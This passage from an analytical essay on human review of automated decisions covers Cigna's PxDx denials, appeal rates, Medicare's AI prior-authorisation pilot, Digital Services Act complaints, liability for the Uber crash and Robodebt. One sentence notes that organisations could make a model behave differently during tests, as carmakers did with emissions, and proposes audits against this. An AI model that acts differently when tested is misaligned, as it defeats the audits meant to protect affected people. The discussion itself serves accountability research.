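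The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the agency's developer trains 100 such models, and 65 would refuse a claimant while 35 would approve her. Assuming her data are accurate, either 35 or 65 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong.

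Freiesleben and colleagues include this among the evidence that can justify reversal, but on its own it seems better suited to triggering a review. The refusal could still be correct, and most of the models support it. But the figure does show that the result depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for an official to spend more time on the claim.

### Evidentiary rights

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people who challenge algorithmic decisions need evidence more than explanations. A loan applicant may understand that a lender refused her because of "insufficient credit history" but be unable to check the lender's data, compare her treatment with that of similar applicants or test whether a correction would change the result. Stewart calls entitlements to do these things evidentiary rights.

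To test the argument, Stewart analysed 168 legal cases from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least $50,000. The table shows how often challengers succeeded in resolved cases, grouped by how well the organisation had explained its decision and whether the challenger obtained evidence about the system.

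| Quality of explanation | Successes with access to evidence | Successes without access |
|---|---|---|
| High | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Better explanations made almost no difference, while access to evidence coincided with a very large one. But in six cases against online platforms, challengers with full access still lost because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from some kinds of liability.

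The comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears, and Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may both lead a judge to order disclosure and win at trial. Government agencies and well-funded organisations obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, so their resources may also explain part of the difference. Few resolved cases lacked access, and the paper's tables give conflicting counts of 11 and 13.

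The coding is also a problem. Stewart classified all the cases alone, and in borderline ones counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such claims, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. The data fit the argument that explanation alone is not enough, but they can't show how many more people would succeed if the law gave them access.

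Stewart proposes a right to test the model that made an adverse decision. The affected person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her record. She would see the resulting scores but not the model's code or training data. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

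Maria's test would meet the triggering standard. This would not automatically reverse the decision, but the employer would have to justify the difference, even if it said a person had made the final choice. If the score influenced that person, the employer would have to explain why the score depended on the graduation year. Otherwise, the employer would have to explain why it used the system at all.

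The warehouse worker could enter steady wages and see her score fall to 0.30. The administrator's letter would show that her wages had in fact been steady. Together, the new score and the letter would give the agency strong grounds to pay her. She would also choose which change to test, rather than relying on a counterfactual that the agency selected.

An organisation could cheat by making its model behave differently during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits, mandatory logs and penalties to prevent this. The limit of 50 queries is meant to stop people working out the model's boundaries. Huang and Grote, who also want people to choose their own queries, accept a limit because unrestricted access could reveal private information or let someone copy the model.

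It is unclear whether European law already gives people such a right. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may do so, because it entitles people to express their point of view and to receive information about the decision. But the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would still let the company choose which changes in the data to describe.

A claimant with a right to test the model also has to know what to test. The warehouse worker knows that her employer went bankrupt, but she may not realise that the model treated her back pay as a sign of a new job. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient who knows all his own habits but not which one is causing his headaches. They suggest providing case workers who know the system and the law and can help people choose their queries. They acknowledge that this would cost far more than sending automatic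 explanations, and leave open how much cost is acceptable.

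## Whether case-by-case review can match the volume of decisions

Proper review costs money because reviewers, like case workers who help people test a model, have to spend time on each person. If officials at the benefits agency spend 15 minutes on each of the 100,000 refusals, they need 25,000 hours a year. At 1,650 working hours a year each, that is about 15 full-time reviewers, which an agency that decides a million claims could probably afford. But 15 minutes is hardly enough to phone the warehouse worker, read the administrator's letter and recalculate her income. At an hour per refusal, the agency would need about 61 reviewers.

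At 1.2 seconds each, one official could review 100,000 refusals in 33 hours, less than a working week. A large American insurer reportedly worked at that speed.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. If each review had taken 15 minutes, Cigna would have needed about 270 doctors working full time for those two months.

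The system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), contains a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. Software flags any claim that does not match the list, and a doctor then signs the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening the patient's file. One said 50 denials took ten seconds.

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about the same, so it had been cheaper to pay for them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. Officials estimated that the company would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. An ordinary review of each denial would have cost more than that, so in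 this case fast review allowed Cigna to refuse claims that it would otherwise have paid.

The speed does not prove that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team behind the system, said it simply let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But a doctor who does not open the file cannot find the flagged claims that should be paid. Nick van Terheyden's doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

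Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient lost care. It added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. When patients sued, Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna gave its fullest account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed. It called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and said that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

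No court has yet decided which account is right. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), assumed for the moment that the patients' allegations were true. It dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. It also dismissed the remaining claims of three patients because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their cases.

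Other patients could continue their claims against Cigna. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The court replied that the plans' wording plainly rules out an arrangement in which an algorithm decides and the doctor merely "pushes the button".

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action finish in March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the first complaint.

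### Laws that reserve medical denials to clinicians

Under California law, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The patients also accuse Cigna of breaking this law. The court found their allegation sufficient, partly because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

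Newer state laws address the use of software or the quality of the review. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny care as medically unnecessary and requires the clinician to consider the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent judgment.

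None of these provisions sets a minimum time for a review or limits how many denials a clinician may sign in a day, so insurers can decide how many clinicians to employ. The California court partly filled this gap by treating speed as evidence that nobody exercised judgment. That inference is easy when a review takes 1.2 seconds, but if it took two minutes, a court would need to know what the clinician had read.

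### Why most wrong refusals never reach a reviewer

An agency can avoid most of this work by reviewing a refusal only on request. The number of people it puts right then depends on a chain of events. Suppose that 80% of the 20,000 wrongly refused claimants understand the notice, 10% of those appeal, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong refusals they see, the hit rate used earlier:

20,000 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 960

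The agency corrects 960 wrong refusals, or 4.8% of the total. Reviewing refusals before they take effect would correct 12,000, if reviewers caught errors at the same rate. The table shows what happens if the agency perfects one step and leaves the others unchanged.

| Change | Wrong refusals corrected | Share of the 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 4.8% |
| Everyone understands the notice | 1,200 | 6% |
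| Reviewers catch every wrong refusal | 1,600 | 8% |
| Everyone who understands the notice appeals | 9,600 | 48% |

The share of people who appeal limits the number of corrected errors more than any other factor. If it stays at 10%, even a perfectly clear letter and reviewers who make no mistakes would help only 2,000 people. An agency that spends its whole budget on training reviewers can therefore correct at most a small fraction of its errors.

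Review on request also isn't necessarily more efficient than reviewing every refusal. If correctly refused people are as likely to appeal as wrongly refused people, the agency receives 8,000 appeals. At 15 minutes each, these take 2,000 hours, or about 2.1 hours per corrected refusal. Reviewing all 100,000 refusals takes 25,000 hours and corrects 12,000, which is also about 2.1 hours each. The agency saves money only because most wrongly refused people never appeal. Review on request is more efficient if wrongly refused people are more likely to appeal than correctly refused people.

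### Medicare Advantage

American health insurance provides real figures for parts of this chain. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the government's insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities. These plans often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

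Appeals thus changed about 380,000 decisions, or 9.3% of all denials, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. Appeals can be much rarer in other kinds of insurance. PBS News Hour reported, based on federal data, that customers appealed only about 0.2% of 49 million denials in 2021. Cigna expected appeals against 5% of PxDx denials. If the agency's claimants appealed as often as Medicare Advantage patients, its reviewers would correct 1,380 of the 20,000 wrong refusals. At the 5% rate Cigna expected, they would correct 600, and at 0.2%, only 24.

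A reversal rate of 80.7% may suggest that insurers wrongly deny four requests in five, but the figure covers only the cases that people chose to appeal. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *q* the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every appeal ends correctly, the share of all denials that are wrong is:

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*q* = 0.093 + 0.885*q*

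The appeals data don't establish what share of all denials were wrong. The share would be 9.3% if every unappealed denial was right, and 80.7% if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones.

People who know they have a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose 10% of the agency's wrongly refused claimants who understand the notice appeal, but only 1% of the rightly refused ones do. That makes 1,600 appeals against wrong refusals and 640 against correct ones. Perfect reviewers would reverse 71% of these appeals, although only 20% of all refusals are wrong, so it is unsafe to treat the reversal rate as the error rate for all refusals. It is equally unsafe to assume that a refusal was right because nobody appealed, since illness, debt or poor English can also stop someone with a strong case.

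A reversal may not mean that the original decision was wrong given the information the insurer had. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. Reversal rates also varied widely among insurers, with Centene reversing 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser 51.0%. Kaiser's rate was lower even though its patients appealed only 1.6% of denials, which suggests that rare appeals are not always the strongest ones.

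Estimating *q* requires examining denials that nobody appealed. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, more than eight in ten appeals succeeded in 2019. The sample is old, but if 13% of the 2024 denials were also wrong, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests that year, more than the total number of appeals.

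### Complaints about online platforms

Social media companies handle complaints on a larger scale. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform that has removed their content or suspended their account. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely solely on automation. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million complaints in two years, of which platforms upheld 30%.

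Spending 15 minutes on each complaint would take about 12,500 full-time reviewers, and spending one minute would take 830. The Act doesn't specify a minimum review time, and its wording allows software to do most of the work if staff supervise it. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how many a person read.

The complaints do show that a challenge can reach more people when it is easy to make. Platforms changed nearly 50 million decisions, and users did not need a lawyer or a doctor's letter. But a platform can reverse millions of its decisions and still reject nearly all complaints of one kind. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Pascal Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites a study of how platforms respond to reports of illegal content by HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. In that study, the success rate for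 internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (Maynard), a personal blog's tally of the platforms' own reports, puts the overall reversal rate for the second half of 2025 at 39.1%.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. There were far fewer of these disputes than internal complaints, and the 52% again covers only cases brought by users persistent enough to continue.

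### What one reviewer cannot see

Even a successful appeal leaves a faulty rule in place. The California court made this point when it let the patients seek an order against Cigna's method. It followed an earlier judgment about Blue Cross, another insurer. That court reasoned that paying one patient would not change how the company handled everyone else's claims.

The reviewer may not realise that the rule is at fault. The agency's model mishandles months with five weekly pay days, and 60 of the people it wrongly refused for that reason have appealed. Suppose another 40 weekly-paid claimants, whom the agency rightly refused in those months, also appeal. At an hour per appeal, the agency needs five officials to review its 8,000 appeals a year. Each official reviews about 1,600, with about 20 of these 100 scattered among them, and reverses about eight of those 20 refusals. He might blame a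 muddled payslip for each one.

The pattern is easier to find if the agency pools the results. Its officials reverse 60% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones, which amounts to 20% of all appeals. They reverse 40 of the 100 appeals from weekly-paid claimants. If these cases were like the others, the agency would expect about 20 reversals, and chance would rarely produce more than 28. An analyst who noticed the difference could examine the rule and then find the affected people who never appealed, which a duty to reopen similar cases would require.

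Pooling reversed refusals to find shared errors works only if officials record why they reversed each one and the agency stores details such as how often the claimant is paid. An analyst who compares hundreds of groups will find some that stand out by chance, so each pattern needs checking. Pooling cannot reveal errors that reviewers never correct, or those that affect only people who never appeal.

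Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body that settles disputes under the Digital Services Act, publishes patterns it finds across complaints. Its first transparency report covered November 2024 to August 2025, when it received nearly 10,000 complaints and issued over 1,500 rulings, according to Courthouse News. It received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026. From these, according to Courthouse News, it reported that the major platforms repeatedly left hateful posts online while removing legitimate ones and wrongly suspending accounts. A single user whose post had disappeared could not have discovered this pattern, but the centre cannot make the platforms correct it because its rulings are not binding.

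The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, may soon be able to look for similar patterns. KFF's figures cannot show which treatments insurers wrongly deny most often, because insurers report only totals for each contract. CMS is piloting the collection of data by plan and service in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### Triage and sampling

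Defenders of individual review can reply that not every case needs the same attention. The agency could send officials only the least certain refusals, those with scores just above the threshold. Suppose there are 30,000 of these, of which 12,000 are wrong, and the other 70,000 refusals have high scores and include 8,000 wrong ones. If officials reverse 60% of the wrong refusals they review and 10% of the correct ones, the two policies compare as follows.

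| | Review all 100,000 | Review the 30,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at 15 minutes each | 25,000 | 7,500 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 12,000 | 7,200 |
| Eligible people still unpaid | 8,000 | 12,800 |
| Mistaken payments added | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Total errors | 16,000 | 14,600 |

Triage takes less than a third of the time needed to review every refusal. It also leaves fewer errors overall, because officials who reviewed the high-scoring refusals would make more mistakes than they corrected. But triage would leave 4,800 more eligible people unpaid. The agency could use some of the time saved for longer reviews. If officials then caught 90% of the wrongful refusals among the least certain cases, they would correct 10,800.

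This policy would help the warehouse worker, whose score of 0.55 was close to the threshold, but not someone the model wrongly scored at 0.95. A systematic error can give a whole group high scores, and triage by uncertainty would then send none of their files to a reviewer.

The agency can also sort cases by what the affected person could lose, for example by reviewing every refusal that could lead to an eviction. High-stakes cases then get reviewed even when the model's confidence is high, but someone has to assess the stakes from a form that may not mention that the applicant is behind on rent.

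A common form of triage in American healthcare uses the requester's record. Under "gold card" programmes, insurers exempt doctors from review if their past requests complied with the insurer's rules. KFF reports that CMS issued a similar rule in December 2025 for certain medical equipment, which lets suppliers qualify for exemption if CMS has approved at least 90% of their requests. Exemptions free reviewers' time without denying anyone care. But they don't protect patients whose doctors remain subject to review, and an insurer that wrongly denies a doctor's requests also damages the record the doctor needs to qualify for exemption.

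KFF also found that insurers with fewer requests per patient tended to deny a larger share of them. UnitedHealth, which had cut the number of services requiring approval and introduced a gold card, received 1.0 request per patient and denied 12.8%. Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. Exemptions would produce this pattern if they removed the easy approvals, but KFF's figures don't measure whether the remaining decisions were more accurate.

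Sampling can measure how often refusals that nobody appealed are wrong, which the agency cannot learn from appeals. If specialists spent an hour on each of 1,000 such refusals, chosen at random, the work would fill less than one full-time post. They could estimate an error rate of about 20% to within two and a half percentage points. The agency could also check whether refusals outside the triage group are as safe as the model's scores imply. But the reviews would directly help only about 200 people. Others who were wrongly refused would benefit only if managers used the result to change the model or extend the reviews.

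### AI help for appellants and reviewers

Because so few people appeal, software that helps claimants write appeals could have a large effect. If it raised the share who appeal from 10% to 50% of those who understand the notice, the agency would receive 40,000 appeals instead of 8,000. If officials spent 15 minutes on each, they would correct 4,800 wrong refusals instead of 960. If the agency hired nobody, they would have three minutes for each appeal. Even if that halved the hit rate to 30%, they would still correct 2,400.

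That estimate may be too generous, because 32,000 of the 40,000 appeals would come from people whom the agency had rightly refused. The software could make their letters as persuasive as those from people wrongly refused, and officials would have less time to distinguish between the two groups. Instead of improving the writing, the software would help more if it prompted claimants for missing evidence, such as proof of when they earned their wages.

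AI could also gather a reviewer's documents and check them against the rules. If this cut a review from 15 minutes to five, the agency would need about five reviewers instead of 15, or it could keep all 15 and give them more time to ring claimants. But if reviews cost less, an organisation may review, and refuse, more claims, as Cigna's nerve test suggests.

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization before its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot. Since January 2026, the pilot has required it in six states for services such as spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes, unless the provider accepts a review before payment. Six private companies use AI to help assess the requests. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS requires licensed clinicians to make any recommendation not to pay. The pilot also takes the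 stakes into account by excluding emergencies and treatments where delay could seriously endanger the patient.

The best study so far, a research letter by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, compared the six states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary".

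Some of those patients may never have received a denial. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection. His clinic then asked him to come in again just to fill out a form, and he hasn't gone. A patient who gives up at this stage has no decision to appeal, so even a perfect appeals system would not help him.

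AI has not prevented delays either. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. It reports widespread delays and denials, and accounts of harm to patients. After a second release in October, TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* noted that CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems within the first three months. The director of the CMS centre running the pilot told KFF Health News that the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

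The companies have a financial reason to deny claims. *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), from the public radio station HPPR, reports that they receive a percentage of the savings from denied claims. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, says CMS's own actuary warned that this gave them "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS says it will penalise inappropriate decisions and high appeal rates. The penalty for high appeal rates is a crude form of pooling, and a company could avoid it by making better decisions or making appeals harder.

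One of the companies, Cohere Health in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. That division of labour would be sensible because a person would handle every possible refusal, but it would require many reviewers. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* cites an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62% of Texas requests succeeded at the first attempt. Clinicians would therefore have to examine at least 38 of every 100 requests, and critics quoted by TechTarget expect clinicians with such workloads to defer to the software. CMS could test this by publishing how long clinicians spend on each request and how often they approve one that the software marked as doubtful.

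## Who answers for the harm when a human has approved the decision

A clinician or official who defers to the software still signs the refusal. Some people see that signature as a safeguard because it makes someone answerable, while others see it as a way to blame an employee for a system that other people designed.

The first view starts from the fact that nobody can question, discipline or sue a model. A tribunal can ask the official who refused the warehouse worker why he ignored the administrator's letter. If he expects that question, he has a reason to read the letter. He can also answer for the decision even if he rarely catches errors, which is why Crootof and colleagues list accountability separately from correction.

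The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its designers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines a crash in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The employee at the wheel had to watch for problems and take over if necessary, but she had not needed to do anything for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, because nobody had programmed it to recognise people crossing the road away from a crossing. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds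 before impact, roughly the time a person takes to react.

Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law did not hold Uber accountable in any form. This slightly overstates the case, since Uber reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family within weeks. The driver had some responsibility, because she was looking down, allegedly at her phone, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly.

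### How much the reviewer could have changed

Chiodo and colleagues use computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute, to describe how much control a reviewer has. They treat the system as a program, *T*, that sometimes stops to ask a person a question, the person's answers as a function, *f*, and the two together as *T^f*. Changing *T* can change what *T^f* does even if *f* stays the same. A competent official may therefore be an effective safeguard in one system but useless in another.

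They distinguish three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, the person can let the program finish or stop it, but cannot otherwise affect the result.
- In endpoint action, the program asks one question that matters, and the person's answer is the final output.
- In involved interaction, the program asks repeatedly and uses each answer in its next calculation.

Asking officials a question counts as involving them in the decision only if their answer could change the result. If the benefits agency asked officials twenty questions and ignored the answers, the officials would still only be monitoring.

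An official who can only hold back a letter, leaving the claim undecided, has a monitoring role. One who can choose between paying and refusing the claim has an endpoint action. An official in an involved role could correct the warehouse worker's income, rerun the model, ask about her addresses and run it again. Chiodo and colleagues prefer the involved role because the official sees more of what influenced the result. It can also make a large choice manageable, since twenty yes-or-no questions can separate more than a million outcomes, too many for anyone to compare in a list.

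The drawback is that blame becomes harder to assign. Everyone can see who gave a single approval at the end, but after ten exchanges between official and model, it may be unclear which one caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable, but they do not prove it mathematically, and good records would reduce it. The agency could rerun a logged case without one of the official's corrections and see whether the result changed. This test would not settle cases in which two corrections mattered only in combination, as irregular income and address changes did in the more complicated model.

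A single approval also makes it easy to blame the wrong person, because it identifies who acted last but not who set the threshold or allowed thirty seconds for each file. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the reviewer a scapegoat in any of the three arrangements, except in cases of proven malice or serious negligence. Even then, they hold designers responsible for building in checks on the reviewer.

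When nobody can separate the causes, they suggest learning from British asbestos litigation. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and could not prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma the same year, so that a victim could recover full compensation from any one responsible employer.

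Suppose a court held the developer and the agency equally responsible for €10,000 of harm to a refused claimant, and the developer was bankrupt. She would receive €5,000 under the proportional rule, but under Parliament's rule she could collect the full €10,000 from the agency, which would bear the risk of not recovering the developer's share.

### Knowledge, control and legal exposure

The table follows responsibility for the warehouse worker's refusal from the developer to the reviewer. The claims open to her would vary by country.

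| | What they are likely to know | What they control | What she could sue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model works and where it tested badly | Model, training data and instructions | Injury from a defective product; sometimes negligence or discrimination |
| Deployer (the agency) | Appeal results, complaints and override figures | Whether to use the model, the threshold, the form and staffing | Arrears through an appeal; damages for data protection breaches or other unlawful conduct |
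| Manager | Workloads, targets and warnings from staff | Time per file and permission to override | Usually nothing personally, unless she can prove deliberate or reckless abuse of office |
| Reviewer | Her file, the score and perhaps an explanation | One decision | Usually nothing personally; the employer may discipline him |

The reviewer's name is on the decision letter, but he knows the least about the model and controls only one case. He is responsible if he had the administrator's letter and the time to read it. If the agency never asked for evidence like that letter, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the form and decided to rely on it.

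Developers often argue that their customers make the decisions. In 2024, a federal court in California rejected a version of that defence at an early stage of *Mobley v. Workday*. It let an unsuccessful job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

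### When judges' discretion excuses the score

Two American courts allowed risk scores in sentencing because a judge could depart from them. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court considered a questionnaire-based score for the risk of reoffending and a test for substance abuse. It held that judges could use the results to tailor a sentence, for example when deciding on probation, but not as aggravating factors or to set the sentence's total length. The scores were to supplement a judge's own evaluation, not replace it.

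The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach in *State v. Loomis* six years later. Eric Loomis could not examine how COMPAS had calculated his risk because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The court required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including that the method was secret and that studies had questioned how it classified minority offenders. It also barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

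A judge's discretion can correct for a wrong score only if the judge can recognise that it is wrong. The judge learns from the warnings that COMPAS may overestimate some defendants' risk, but not whether it has overestimated this defendant's. In the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, most judges who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance.

A judge's discretion also makes an error in the score harder to challenge. When a trial judge says he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, as Loomis's judge did, the defendant has to show what sentence he would have received with a different score. The defendant also cannot recover damages from the judge, whose discretion makes the use of the score acceptable, because American judges are immune from such claims over their judicial decisions.

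Defenders of the two rulings can rightly point out that a judge hears both sides, gives reasons in open court and can be reversed on appeal, which makes a score less dangerous than it would be alone. A benefits official who reviews a refusal in thirty seconds provides none of these protections, so the agency could not rely on the rulings to excuse its own model.

### Robodebt

Australian government compliance officers used to investigate about 20,000 files a year in which tax records disagreed with the income a benefit recipient had declared. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The Robodebt scheme changed this in 2015, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department began to treat the tax figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it, and it aimed to keep staff out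 of most cases.

If a recipient did not explain the difference, Robodebt spread the income evenly over the period. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. If she had correctly claimed benefits while out of work, the system now showed a debt. Robodebt assumed without proof that income was earned evenly, whereas an official who divides the warehouse worker's back pay by four has a letter proving that she earned it that way.

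The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The New Daily (2026) reports that some of them borrowed money or went without food, and some took their own lives.

People did catch the fault in Robodebt, although a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed their directions in each case but otherwise carried on as before. It did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish these rulings, other recipients could not easily learn of them.

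Cases in the Federal Court led to the change that the tribunal could not bring about. In the first, in 2019, the department recalculated the debt to nil, hoping to end the dispute without a ruling on averaging. The government's chief legal adviser then said that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled a second case and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averages.

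Compensation came in stages:

| Announced, or approved by the court | What the government undertook | Sum in Australian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Refunds to about 381,000 people | $746 million |
| May 2020 | Cancellation of debts | $1.751 billion |
| June 2021 | First class action settlement, paid in 2022 | $112 million |
| June 2026 | Compensation under the second settlement | Up to $475 million |
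| June 2026 | Legal and administrative costs | Up to $73.5 million |

The refunds and cancelled debts in the table are the Royal Commission's figures, which are slightly lower than the court's. The first settlement covered interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, but most of that appears to be debts the government was never entitled to collect.

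About 125,000 people have registered for the second settlement. Those who had money taken can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss. People who repaid nothing can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone who wants more can ask for an individual assessment, which can award up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. A company that funded the litigation receives $35 million, or about 7% of the compensation.

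Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed payments. The court expected the last payments by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after robodebt began.

The inquiries into individuals concentrated on senior officials rather than front-line staff. An investigation of 16 people found that 12 had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in all, according to ACOSS, which represents community services. Two former department heads committed 25 of the breaches, but the commissioner could not punish them because they had already left. Parliament had to amend the law during the investigation to make clear that it could cover former heads, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Four people still working for the government received sanctions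 including fines, demotions and reprimands, SBS reported.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of six people (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). One had intentionally misled another department while the government was preparing the scheme, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who had initiated the scheme, and blamed the departments for his failure to notice misleading advice (SBS, *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*).

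Individual responsibility still mattered to the victims' compensation. The Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen before the 2021 settlement. The lawyers used them to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or disregarded the risk of harm. The government settled before a trial could test the allegation. Justice Beach thought that if the victims had proved misfeasance by the officials, the government's liability would have been easy to establish, because the officials had acted in the course of their jobs.

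### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

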